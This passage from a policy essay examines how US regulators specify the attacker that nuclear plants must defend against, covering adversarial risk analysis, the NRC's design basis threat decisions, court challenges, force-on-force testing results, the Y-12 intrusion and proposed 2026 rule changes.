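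In one example, the US government has to decide whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what it chose. The analysts proceed as follows:

1. They describe two types of attacker, one with a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2.
2. For each type, they write down a range for how much the attackers value success, a range for how likely they think success is, and a range for how likely they think it is that there are marshals.
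3. A computer draws one value from each range, works out whether attackers with those views would attempt a hijacking, and repeats this 10,000 times.
4. The first type attempts a hijacking in 84 per cent of the draws and the second in 39 per cent, which gives an overall probability of 0.75.
5. The analysts use that figure in the government's own decision. On a scale where 100 is the best outcome, marshals score 74 and no marshals 46.

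The figures are all invented, so they are not evidence about real air marshals. With the other figures unchanged, marshals would be the better choice at any probability above about 0.31, so only a large error in the 0.75 would change the choice.

The second step is difficult because the government has to guess how likely attackers think it is that there are marshals. That depends on how they expect the government to decide, which depends on what they think it expects them to do, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua continue this reasoning until the defender has no more useful information, then use a deliberately vague probability and check whether changing it would change the advice. Other analysts stop sooner. For example, *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (2025) assumes that the attackers do not expect the defender to think strategically. It also notes that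 researchers have used the method to model roadside bombs and piracy.

Knowing what attackers believe can be valuable. In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, a defender has secretly divided her resources equally between two sites. Attackers will see any resources she moves but not the original division, and she thinks they overestimate what she has at the first site. In the model, her best choice is to move 15 per cent of the total from the first site to the second. Attackers then still believe that the second site is weaker, and she expects them to choose it 94 per cent of the time. Because it now has 65 per cent of her resources, the chance of stopping the attack rises from 50 to about 63 per cent. If she has misjudged them and they attack the first site, the chance falls to 35 per cent. A defender who planned for the worst case would leave the resources equally divided.

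### What the models can get wrong

Analysts have to guess what attackers want, and models that minimise the worst case usually assume that attackers want to do as much damage as possible. The 2008 review from the National Academies pointed out that if they want something else, the defender does better than the model predicts. In the example of the two sites, attackers who prefer B for its symbolic value do damage of 40 when the money is split, which is less than the 50 the plan allowed for. This holds only if the model counts everything the defender cares about. If attackers want to cause panic and the model counts only deaths, the real loss may be larger than its worst case. An analysis of smallpox defences reprinted with the review acknowledges that treating one side's loss as the other side's gain is at best an approximation.

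Real attackers also may not choose well. Rios and Rios Insua say that research on terrorists supports treating them as rational, because they tend to use limited resources where they can do a lot of damage with a good chance of success. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, an essay on Gwern.net, disagrees, arguing that terrorist groups contradict and sabotage themselves and that people join them largely for company and status. If that is right, using a worst-case model means spending money to defend against attacks that a cleverer enemy would choose, and the two-site owner might do better to protect A. That still would not justify relying on the 80–20 estimate, because even attackers who plan badly can notice a new fence.

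Analysts using adversarial risk analysis can allow for clumsy attackers by widening the ranges, but they then need to judge how clumsy the attackers are. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, which compares the approaches on screening shipping containers for radioactive material, concludes that judging what attackers will decide is complex and that the newer methods help break the task into parts. An expert may find it easier to say what a group wants and what it can afford than how likely it is to attack a port. But nobody has shown that the answers are more accurate, and someone who understands the group poorly will get the parts wrong too.

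A model can't predict an attack that its builders left out. Suppose the example has a third site, C, which would lose 70 if attacked and which nobody thought of. The owner who split the money believes that the worst case is 50, but attackers who notice C will attack it. Event trees have the same limitation. Brown and Cox recommend spending more on resilience, the ability to keep a system running or restore it quickly whatever has damaged it. An electricity company that can reroute power around any lost substation does not need to know how attackers would destroy one. This resembles capabilities-based planning. Resilience helps less where the damage is permanent, as after a theft of plutonium.

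### One standard for every site

Engineers who use a design basis threat already reason like game theorists within a single plant, because they judge the plant by its weakest path. They don't ask whether the attackers would choose a different plant or another kind of target.

Among the sites a rule covers, a uniform standard works fairly well against attackers who compare targets, because no site is noticeably easier to attack than the others. But it equalises only the chance of success, so expected losses can still differ. If the specified attackers would fail 90 per cent of the time at two plants where a successful attack would cause losses of 100 and 80, the expected losses are 10 and 8, and attackers who want to do the most damage will still prefer the first. Golany and his co-authors' result implies that the first plant should have somewhat more protection. The gap is small when sites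 are similar, as most power reactors are, and regulators deal with larger differences by exempting sites such as research reactors.

Diversion to sites outside the rule is a bigger problem. Suppose site A is a reactor and site B is a chemical works that no such rule covers. The reactor's owner meets the standard and cuts the possible loss there from 100 to 10, so attackers who can see this go to the chemical works and do damage of 80. The country's worst loss falls from 100 to 80, as it would have if the owner had cut the reactor's loss only to 80. Spending beyond that did nothing against these attackers, though it would still help against people who wanted to attack a reactor in particular. Brown and Cox worry that federal terrorism insurance leaves more targets like the chemical works, since owners who expect compensation have less reason to protect themselves.

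The case for the rule is much stronger if an attack on the reactor would do far more damage than an attack on anything else within reach. If it would cause a loss of 1,000, diverting the attackers to the chemical works cuts the loss by 920. Whether the standard is worth its cost therefore depends partly on how much damage an attack on the next most attractive target would do. A nuclear regulator has no authority over chemical works, so only the government as a whole can make that comparison.

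## Whether a specification removes the likelihood judgement or hides it

A regulator can write a design basis threat without publishing the chance of an attack, but it still has to decide which attackers and weapons to leave out. That is hard to do without some idea of how likely they are or what it would cost to stop them. In the United States, enough of the votes, drafts and court papers are public to show how officials made these decisions.

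### Enemies of the United States

The oldest exclusion is 10 CFR 50.13, the 1967 rule that exempts plants from defending against enemies of the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission, which later became the NRC, had to decide whether reactors near Cuba needed protection from missiles. It reasoned that owners could not practicably design reactors to withstand every modern weapon, and that the armed forces already defended the country against such attacks. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1968. The Commission did not need to estimate how likely a Cuban attack was, because an electricity company could not have stopped one.

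The reasoning is less clear for terrorists. The rule covers foreign governments and other persons, and by 2007 the NRC had not defined "enemy". In 1994 the nuclear industry argued that the rule excused plants from defending against truck bombs. The NRC disagreed, because an operator can build a vehicle barrier but cannot stop a missile. In comments on a new design basis threat rule in 2005 and 2006, the industry argued that assuming any stronger attacker would conflict with the 1967 rule. The NRC disagreed in 2007, saying that an attacker could exceed the design basis threat without being an enemy of the United States.

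The boundary therefore depends on what the NRC thinks operators can reasonably do, which makes it hard to keep cost out of the decision. The NRC may not consider cost when it decides what protection is adequate, but courts have ruled that it may when it asks for more than that. In 1994 it did so openly, classing the defence against truck bombs as an extra, a "matter of prudence", and carrying out a cost-benefit analysis of the barriers.

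### How officials chose the 2003 attacker

*Nuclear Power Plants* (GAO, 2006) compares the NRC staff's drafts, the industry's comments and the commissioners' votes on the stronger design basis threat that the NRC adopted in April 2003.

The staff had been developing a screening method since 1999. They first dropped any capability that a foreign army was more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining capability, they asked who had used it, in what kind of country, how often, against what targets, and how easily others could get it. They gave less weight to a weapon seen only in civil wars, because plotters in the United States would find it harder to stay hidden and supplied. Most of these questions are about likelihood, although the staff did not put numbers on the answers.

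The staff chose the number of attackers in a similar way. The secret figure is within the size range of most known terrorist cells. The staff rejected a larger one because a bigger group would be more likely to attract attention before it attacked. They also concluded that several cells, like those of 11 September 2001, would not necessarily all attack one plant. Members of the public later asked why plants did not have to defend against 19 attackers, the number who took part that day. The NRC replied that one government report had counted four separate hijackings, while the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. Counting the hijackings separately gives a precedent for about five attackers instead of 19. Choosing between those figures means judging how likely it is that a group of 19 would send everyone to the same place.

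In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to federal agencies, state governments and the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, objected to several parts of it.

| Part of the draft | Industry's objection | What staff then recommended | What commissioners decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | A bomb that size was improbable, the police would probably detect it, and some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | The smaller size that the industry had proposed, because terrorists had rarely used larger bombs | Agreed with staff |
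| Weapons | One would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and another would cost $1 million to $7 million a site to defend against, plus up to $2 million a year | A shorter list, without several weapons that terrorists had rarely used | Removed two more |
| Violent insider | Equipment would cost $2 million to $8 million a site, and extra staff $5 million a year | No change | Kept the insider, but accepted that vetting and monitoring employees reduces the likelihood of one |

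Commissioners also cut the weight of equipment and explosives that each attacker could carry.

The staff had strong evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, though nobody had used it there. The other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for the removal in the memorandum recording their decision. In written votes, one commissioner called the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that terrorists were increasingly likely to use them but wanted staff to study whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope with them. A commissioner who wanted to keep both weapons told GAO that he supported including one of them because the defence against it was affordable.

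Cost therefore affected at least one vote, in favour of more protection. A decision about cost also implies one about likelihood. Defending all 65 sites against the expensive weapon in the table would have cost up to $130 million a year, besides the initial outlay. Suppose a successful attack with it would cost $100 billion, and the defence would always prevent one. Leaving the weapon out of the specification to save money would then imply a judgement that the chance of such an attack was below about 1 in 770 a year, but no commissioner had to state or defend a figure like that.

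Critics saw the changes as evidence that the industry had too much power. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress that the audit detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" (*Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*). GAO wrote more cautiously of the appearance of influence. The head of the threat assessment staff denied making changes solely because of the industry's views.

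The evidence fits both accounts. Staff cut the bomb to exactly the size the industry had suggested, but they kept the insider and at least one weapon the industry had opposed. Most vehicle bombs that terrorists had used were smaller than the size staff chose. The same staff analysed the intelligence and heard the industry's cost estimates in the same few months, so an outsider cannot tell which changed their minds.

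GAO recommended that a different office deal with the industry, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force cannot reasonably be expected to defend against. The NRC replied that it had analysed the threat and dealt with the industry at the same time only to move quickly after the 2001 attacks, and had gone back to analysing the threat first. According to a later GAO update, another branch now evaluates outside comments first, and the threat staff seek comments only after giving senior managers an initial assessment.

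The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation on criteria. It denied that its decisions were arbitrary, and said that detailed criteria could unduly restrict its judgement and that the voting records explained its reasons well enough. The last claim is unconvincing for the two weapons, because the commissioners gave different reasons in their votes for removing them and the memorandum contained none. GAO replied that it wanted only general criteria, which would leave the commissioners free to decide.

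### The Energy Department's stronger attacker

The Department of Energy has sites where saboteurs could also release radioactive material, so it writes its own design basis threat. Its officials told GAO they used intelligence similar to the NRC's to set the number of attackers. Both agencies also analysed past vehicle bombs in much the same way.

Even so, the department included several weapons and other capabilities that the NRC left out, and GAO judged the NRC's requirements for preventing sabotage generally less rigorous. The NRC's staff had described a long-standing commitment to give comparable facilities comparable protection. Since the two agencies had similar intelligence, the difference probably came mostly from their views of what they could ask of a site. Taxpayers pay to guard the department's sites, but private companies pay to guard power plants, which would have needed substantial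 extra security against the additional weapons.

The department assumes an even stronger attacker at sites that store nuclear weapons, or material for making them, because a theft or detonation there would be far worse than sabotage. Officials at both agencies call this a graded approach. Part of the argument for it is that thieves need a stronger force than saboteurs, because thieves have to fight their way out and saboteurs may be willing to die inside. The other part is about risk. If a successful attack would do 100 times as much damage, it makes sense to guard against attackers who are much less likely to come.

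The department also revised its design basis threat more often. It issued a new one in May 2003, a month after the NRC did, and revised it in October 2004 and again in November 2005. The last revision came 11 months before the October 2006 deadline for sites to comply fully with the requirements on sabotage. The NRC's commissioners, by contrast, said they expected a period of "regulatory stability" in which plants could adjust. Operators benefit from that stability, but it also means that the assumed attacker may stay the same for reasons unrelated to what real attackers can do.

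### Leaving out aircraft

The NRC left attack from the air out of the 2007 rule on the grounds that private guards could not shoot down an airliner, but that did not settle whether plants should have barriers against one. About 820 public comments asked the NRC to consider "beamhenges", which are shields of steel beams and cables that would stand some distance from the reactor buildings, or similar barriers.

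In the commissioners' votes on the NRC's *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), Commissioner Edward McGaffigan wrote that air marshals, stronger cockpit doors and other measures had made aircraft attacks "extremely improbable", and that beamhenges would add "almost no additional protection at exorbitant cost". He also argued that barriers did not belong in a rule about the attackers that guards must be able to defeat. Because he explained his decision, readers can dispute his judgements of probability and cost.

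McGaffigan also defended leaving very large ground forces out of the design basis threat. About 8,000 security officers guarded 64 plant sites, roughly 25 a shift at each, and they would be fighting from protected positions. He thought attackers would probably need several times as many people to be confident of winning, and that such a large group would have to train together, making the police much more likely to notice them. If he was right, plants were safer than the design basis threat alone implied, though his argument depends partly on his estimate of how often the police would notice such groups.

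Gregory Jaczko was the only one of the five commissioners to disapprove of any part of the rule. He wanted it to cover several vehicle bombs in one attack, which the press had reported overseas, and attackers who arrive by air and then fight on the ground. He did not claim that the intelligence showed a need for either, but he wanted the rule to be broad enough for the NRC to add them later. He did not object to leaving out aircraft crashes at existing plants, because the NRC had already ordered those plants to prepare for large fires and explosions.

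Jaczko also complained that the NRC had no public criteria for choosing the attacker's characteristics and no adequate definition of an enemy of the state. He proposed a limit on operators' responsibility that did not depend on cost. Operators should do whatever they could without the government having to promote private paramilitary forces, and the government should handle any attack beyond that. For this he suggested teams of federal, state and local police who would train at the plants, modelled on the existing teams that rescue people from collapsed buildings. His limit is clearer than "reasonable", although officials would still have to decide when a guard force becomes a paramilitary one.

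Jaczko also wanted new reactors to withstand airliner crashes. In February 2009 the NRC announced a rule requiring companies that apply to build reactors to assess how well their designs would avoid or limit the damage. The NRC still classed a crash as beyond the design basis.

### The appeals court ruling

The State of New York and two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, challenged the 2007 rule in court. Public Citizen and its allies argued in their brief that what private guards can reasonably be expected to defend against should not decide the scope of the design basis threat.

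The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, rejected the challenge in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The majority held that the NRC had not invented a new standard. In its view, the agency had always considered whether a threat was credible and whether private guards could reasonably be expected to fight it, but had deliberately never set a precise standard so that it could stay flexible. On this reading, likelihood had been part of the design basis threat from the start, as a minimum that a threat had to reach before the NRC would consider it.

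The majority compared an airliner to a missile, since a crash leaves no attackers for guards to fight. The NRC had decided on that basis that aircraft were outside the rule, so it did not have to consider beamhenges. The challengers pointed out that the NRC had required barriers against trucks in 1994. The judges answered that those barriers were an extra precaution, so they did not show that adequate protection required barriers against aircraft.

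The challengers also argued that any limit on the size of a guard force must really be about cost. The court found nothing in the record to support this, and suggested that a private "standing army" might be impractical for other reasons. It added that because other measures provided adequate protection, the NRC could lawfully have considered cost in deciding whether to add aircraft to the design basis threat. So once the NRC has judged existing protection adequate, it can lawfully reject any further protection as too expensive.

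Judge Sidney Thomas, dissenting in part, agreed that what private guards can reasonably do was an acceptable test for dividing the work between companies and the government, but he thought the NRC had not justified leaving out aircraft. Nobody disputed that the threat was credible. The NRC relied on its own recent studies of a limited number of plants, which found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release dangerous radioactivity. Thomas pointed out that all the studies in the record, some of which the NRC had commissioned, concluded that some plants might not withstand being hit by an airliner. According to one, even a light aircraft hitting the control building could cause a meltdown. The majority replied that the worst case would require several failures at once.

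Judges in such cases ask only whether an agency acted arbitrarily or against the law, and the majority quoted an earlier decision that had upheld the NRC's conclusion about air attack "right or wrong". The ruling is therefore good evidence that the NRC's method is legal, but much weaker evidence that the agency estimated the danger correctly.

### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security rules "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC (2026) published its proposal on 26 June. The agency describes the change as a move from prescriptive rules to performance-based, risk-informed criteria, which would let operators of very different reactors choose different defences.

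The proposal keeps the design basis threat but changes what operators must do about it. They would have to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance", with the aim of keeping any radiation release below a dose limit. The NRC would no longer require plants to have at least ten armed responders, and some sites could rely on outside police.

The NRC can therefore require less protection without changing the attacker it specifies. In the earlier example of a site with a fence, a door and a vault, the defence's effectiveness against the same attackers fell from 0.72 to 0.40 when guards took 180 seconds to arrive instead of 120. If police needed ten minutes, every alarm at that site would come too late. A site could still rely on police if attackers would need much longer than ten minutes to cause a serious release, which may be true of some new reactors. Whether the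 change is reasonable depends on whether the NRC allows it only at such sites.

The NRC estimates that the package would save $561 million over 30 years at a 7 per cent annual discount rate, or $1.01 billion at 3 per cent. That is about $45 million or $52 million a year, almost all of it for the industry. Changes to guard forces account for only part of these savings, because the package also changes drug testing, spent fuel storage and the handling of classified information. The NRC's summary of costs and benefits gives no figure for any change in the chance of a successful attack. If such an attack would cost $100 billion, raising the yearly chance of one across all plants by about 1 in 2,000 would cancel out savings of $50 million a year. The NRC evidently thinks the increase would be smaller than that, or zero, since it says the changes would maintain protection against credible threats.

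The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, thinks the rule would make plants much easier to attack. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, called the rule an attempt to save reactor owners money. The group mainly objects that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that could cause severe damage and release more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Lyman also argued that local police have other priorities, might arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists.

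UCS also criticised the NRC for recently closing its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, where the threat assessment staff who recommended the 2003 attacker had worked. The group welcomed one provision, which would strengthen protection against theft of some fuels, including high-assay low-enriched uranium. Many experimental small reactors would use this fuel, which could help terrorists build a nuclear weapon.

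UCS responded to the proposal on the day the NRC unveiled it, and did not quantify the danger either. Its point about a larger release than at Three Mile Island is strong because it concerns what the rule would permit and does not depend on how likely an attack is. The public had 31 days to comment, until 27 July, compared with 105 days for the rule that took effect in 2007. The NRC planned to issue the final version on 12 January 2027.

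### One judgement or many

The strongest argument for a specification is that somebody accountable makes the judgement once. If each company estimated the chance of an attack on its own plant, it would save money by concluding that it was tiny. The commissioners do not pay for the guards, have access to intelligence, and sign their votes. Congress can give them a list of factors to consider, and anybody affected can take them to court.

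But the public can check the judgement only if the reasons are public, and they have not always been. Readers can argue with McGaffigan's views on aircraft, but they don't know which two weapons were removed in 2003 or why most commissioners voted to remove them. An official who wanted to save the industry money could have described an attacker that was cheap to defend against and called it credible. Nothing in the record shows that anybody did this, but the NRC's procedures would have made it hard to detect.

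Publishing a probability would not have solved the problem. Nobody in 2003 could have given a defensible estimate of the chance that terrorists would use a particular weapon against an American reactor, and officials could have chosen a number that gave the answer they wanted.

It would help more to record why the regulator left out each threat, because the reason determines when to review the decision. If a weapon was left out because terrorists rarely use it, officials should reconsider when attacks with it become more common. If it was left out because the defence costs too much, officials should check the price every few years. If the armed forces are supposed to deal with the attack, somebody has to confirm that they can. The NRC could publish most of this without naming the weapons.

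## Whether sites built to a specification hold when tested

An operator can write a convincing plan for defeating the specified attacker, and the NRC can approve it, before anybody knows whether the guards could carry it out. The NRC therefore runs force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" vital equipment at a working plant. Inspectors who watched mock attacks have told operators that their guards needed to move and identify targets better so as not to shoot each other, a problem that nobody would have found by reading a plan.

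### How a mock attack runs

Congress requires an exercise at each plant at least once every three years. In 2025 an inspection went as follows:

1. Inspectors spent a week touring the plant, studying its defence plan and playing out attacks on a mock-up of the site. Members of US Special Operations Command helped them write scenarios aimed at its weak points.
2. Over the next two weeks, the mock attackers turned each scenario into a detailed mission and rehearsed it. The operator also received the mission plan, so that its staff could prepare the simulations, and it could object to anything unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.
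3. In a second week on site, the attackers carried out their missions against one group of guards while another group protected the plant for real. Both sides fired blanks and laser pulses, and wore sensors that registered hits.
4. Inspectors judged the outcome and checked that the operator had recorded any weaknesses for correction.

The operator knows weeks ahead that the exercise is coming. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plant's guards know that the mock attack will come within a several-hour window, but not what form it will take.

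The attackers try to destroy a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably severely damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. If any one of three pumps could keep the core cool, the attackers would have to destroy all three. The table shows how inspectors scored the exercises, with the 2025 results taken from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

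| Outcome | What happened | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set but not all of it | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed the whole target set | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something went wrong with the exercise, so inspectors could not tell who had won | 0 |

When guards lost an exercise, the operator had to correct the weakness, and usually put temporary measures such as extra patrols in place before the inspectors left. Inspectors sometimes came back for another exercise. But the NRC graded every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 as "green", the lowest of its four grades, which means very low security significance. A loss that gave the attackers everything they needed for a meltdown therefore got the same grade as most of the 41 computer security faults inspectors found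 in 2025.

### Results since the 1990s

Early test results were bad. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and that at 27 of them (47 per cent) the guards failed to stop mock attackers from causing a simulated meltdown. Operators had strengthened their defences before the tests. Lyman is a critic of the industry, but his figures are specific, and he counts plants rather than exercises.

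The NRC shut the programme down that summer. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, and the NRC reinstated the programme after unhappy staff went to the press.

Failures have since become much rarer. From 2018 to 2025 the annual numbers of ineffective exercises were 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2. The NRC carried out 18 force-on-force inspections in 2025 and, according to Nuclear News' *NRC publishes report to Congress on security findings* (2024), the same number in 2023. If 18 a year was typical, guards lost an exercise in about one inspection in 18. Lyman says 5 to 10 per cent of plants fail each year, which is close to that average, although there were no failures in 2020 or 2024.

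This is the best evidence that specifying an attacker produces real protection, especially since the NRC made the attacker stronger in 2003. However, some of the improvement may come from the NRC leading fewer exercises at each inspection. It cut the number from three to two in about 2014, and to one in January 2026, and each cut made it easier for a plant with the same defences to pass. The site in the earlier example, with a fence, a door and a vault, would beat the specified attackers 72 per cent of the time in a single exercise, but would get through two exercises without a loss only 52 per cent of the time, and three only 37 per cent of the time.

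Counting exercises instead of plants avoids this problem in the 2025 results, where guards lost 2 out of 33. But with so few exercises, the true loss rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent. Inspectors also pick scenarios that probe weak points, which makes guards more likely to lose than they would be against attackers who had not studied the site. Guards who know roughly when the attack is coming are more likely to win. Nobody has measured either effect.

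### What the mock attackers may not do

The mock attackers can use only the weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so a regulator could raise the pass rate by describing a weaker attacker. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, NRC staff proposed adding attacker capabilities to the secret part of the description, and the commissioners rejected the proposal 2–2. The pass rate therefore still measured performance against the old description. Critics said at the time that it left out weapons such as rocket-propelled grenades. If they were right, the exercises could not have shown how guards would cope with those weapons.

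The exercises also leave out some of what the description includes. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff told the commissioners they were ending live tests of tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through "unattended openings", narrow passages that cross the security boundary. Other inspections would check those routes instead. Staff would also evaluate an industry-written scoring system that limits how many of the attacker's attributes a single scenario can combine.

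The NRC staff had practical reasons for the limit, since very elaborate scenarios produce artificial fights and the Energy Department already uses a similar one. But the staff also wanted to use intelligence to focus exercises on the most probable attributes, which brings the judgement about likelihood back in at the testing stage. An operator might have a legal duty to defeat an attacker with every attribute on the list but never have to show that it could. Congress had told the NRC to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the staff conceded that some people might think the exercises no longer tested all of it.

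### The intrusion at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons, so the Department of Energy requires it to withstand a very strong attacker. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and walked up to the uranium storage building. They painted slogans, splashed human blood and hammered on the wall before guards arrested them.

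The department's inspector general reported the following month. The activists had set off alarms, but guards were used to false ones. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months, and guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The inspector general wrote of "troubling displays of ineptitude" in responding to alarms. He also blamed a backlog of repairs, poor communication, and federal officials who had largely left security to the contractors. A separate review, led by Brigadier General Sandra Finan, criticised unclear lines of authority in the department's security organisation.

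Failures like these can ruin a defence that seems well designed. If the guards in the fence, door and vault example ignored nine alarms out of ten, the chance of interrupting the attackers would fall from 0.90 to about 0.13, and the defence's effectiveness from 0.72 to 0.10, even with every sensor, barrier and guard still in place.

A force-on-force exercise would probably not have exposed the problem, because guards who expect an attack within hours take alarms seriously. The same was true at the Peach Bottom power plant in Pennsylvania, where local television aired a video of inattentive guards in 2007. NRC inspectors confirmed that several guards had been inattentive on multiple occasions. Guards can therefore beat trained commandos in a scheduled exercise and still miss a few protesters on an ordinary night. The activists at Y-12 never got inside the building, though, so the intrusion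 does not show whether thieves could have taken the uranium.

### Who plays the attackers

Lyman writes that the NRC supplied the mock attackers itself in the 1990s. After the 2001 attacks, it had the industry train a team of guards drawn from many plants. The industry chose Wackenhut, which guarded many of those plants, to manage the team. In September 2004, GAO told Congress that this raised questions about the team's independence, and noted that the Energy Department had accused Wackenhut of cheating on earlier exercises. The department's inspector general had reported in January 2004 that guards at Y-12 saw computer simulations of the planned attacks before a test in 2003.

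The NRC does not let guards take part in mock attacks on the plants where they work, and its inspectors and military advisers supervise the attack team. The NRC reported in 2013 that the attackers were credible and well trained. The Nuclear Energy Institute now manages one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. In 2019 the commissioners allowed operators to set up more teams if NRC staff approve them.

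Experienced guards should make capable opponents, because they know how plants defend themselves. But they have a conflict of interest, because they work for an industry that suffers when a plant fails an exercise. NRC staff list three safeguards against such conflicts: independent attackers, standard laser equipment that the NRC provides, and scenarios that the NRC writes. None applies to the exercises that operators run themselves every year, even when NRC inspectors are watching.

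### Handing the exercises to operators

In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop leading exercises. The staff paper of February 2026 instead recommended two exercises in a single NRC visit, because one exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack. Operators could write the scenarios, but the NRC would choose the target sets, the direction of attack and the attackers' attributes, and would have to approve the scenarios. The staff also wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and to stop issuing a finding just because the guards had lost. They thought the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over the scenarios.

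The commissioners accepted the larger role for operators and the end of the labels, but not the second exercise. They also decided to phase out exercises led by the NRC, a change the staff had not proposed. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) gives the date of the decision as 2 April, though the agency dates the vote to 3 April. Until the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will lead one exercise at each inspection and inspect another run by the operator. After that, its inspectors will observe a single exercise run by the operator. The commissioners expect to move away from laser equipment and mock attackers provided by the NRC, and want a transition plan by June 2028.

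The NRC explains the change partly by the plants' good record and partly by efficiency. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the wider overhaul of security inspections will take about half the resources previously needed. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, said that operators would make the scenarios more realistic because they know their plants better, and that the NRC would still pick the target.

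Groom's point about knowledge is a good reason to let operators help with the planning, but a weaker reason to let them run the test, because people who know a plant well also know which attacks would expose its weaknesses. The industry had proposed much the same arrangement before September 2001, which Orrik called "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford".

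The NRC also told Gardner (2026), reporting for Reuters, that moving from pass-or-fail grading to training would "significantly" reduce concerns about conflicts of interest. This is partly right, because an operator that faces no penalty for losing has less reason to arrange an easy win. But it also has less reason to spend money on avoiding a loss, and NRC staff warned in their paper that people might see the change as reducing operators' accountability.

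Lyman told Reuters that the new exercises would be a "dog-and-pony show" and doubted that they would comply with the law. The law requires the NRC to "conduct" security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises, and to reduce conflicts of interest as it judges "necessary and appropriate". The second requirement gives the agency a lot of discretion, but it is harder to say whether watching an operator's exercise counts as conducting an evaluation.

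The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if they see significant declines in performance. Inspectors can still notice guards who arrive late or leave a door uncovered, but the plan makes declines harder to measure. Without formal outcomes, the NRC can no longer publish an annual count of lost exercises, so Congress and the public will not be able to compare guards' performance in 2027 with 2018.

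Guards may also practise less. A rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 would loosen several security requirements, including by cutting each guard's tactical drills from four a year to two and full exercises from one a year to one every three years. Experienced guards may not need as much practice as the current rule requires, but the cut would come in the same period that the NRC gives up its own test of whether guards are ready.

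Anyone who writes a specification for another field, such as the protection of AI models, has to decide who will test the defences as well as which attacker they must stop. The safeguards that NRC staff listed are a sensible minimum, and an operator should not be able to choose its own attackers or scenario. Y-12 is a reason to add unannounced tests with intruders much weaker than the specified attacker. Testers should also be free to try attacks that the specification leaves out. A site need not fail if one of those attacks succeeds, but the regulator would learn what to add to the specification.

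## Published or secret descriptions of the attacker

The NRC deliberately divides its description of the attacker between a public regulation and documents that very few people can read. Whoever stages a mock attack has to know how many attackers to send and how to arm them. People who read in the NRC's annual report that the guards won cannot learn either of these things, so they cannot tell how hard the test was.

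### The American layers

| Layer | Contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation (10 CFR 73.1) | Types of attacker, weapon, vehicle and inside help, without quantities | Anyone |
| Adversary characteristics documents and their guidance | Size of the force, specific weapons, ammunition, vehicles and bomb sizes | People who need the information for their work and have passed checks, with a clearance for classified parts |
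| Technical basis | The reasons for each figure, drawn largely from intelligence | People with a clearance and a need to know |

Much of the restricted material is safeguards information, a US category of protected but unclassified nuclear security information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* lists the adversary characteristics document as an example, along with alarm layouts, patrol routes and the arrival times of outside forces. Readers must have a "need to know" and pass both an FBI criminal records check and a background check or approved substitute, though people in certain occupations are exempt from the checks. Anyone who mails a document must seal it in two envelopes, and the outer one must not indicate what is inside. Staff can work on the information only on computers that unauthorised people cannot reach through a network, and anyone who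 discloses it without permission risks civil and criminal penalties.

According to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, the rules for handling safeguards information electronically are "very restrictive" and inconsistent with the information being unclassified. The NRC wants to let people view this information on networked computers, if the data stay on a protected system, and discuss it over commercial encrypted phones without asking the agency to approve the encryption first.

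### Commenting on figures nobody can see

When the NRC wrote the regulation that took effect in 2007, several commenters accused it of secret rulemaking. They argued that the real standard was in the restricted documents, that the public could not comment intelligently on it, and that the agency could change it without telling anyone. The nuclear industry had a similar complaint and wanted the documents made formally part of the regulation, so that the NRC could not assume a stronger attacker without consulting operators.

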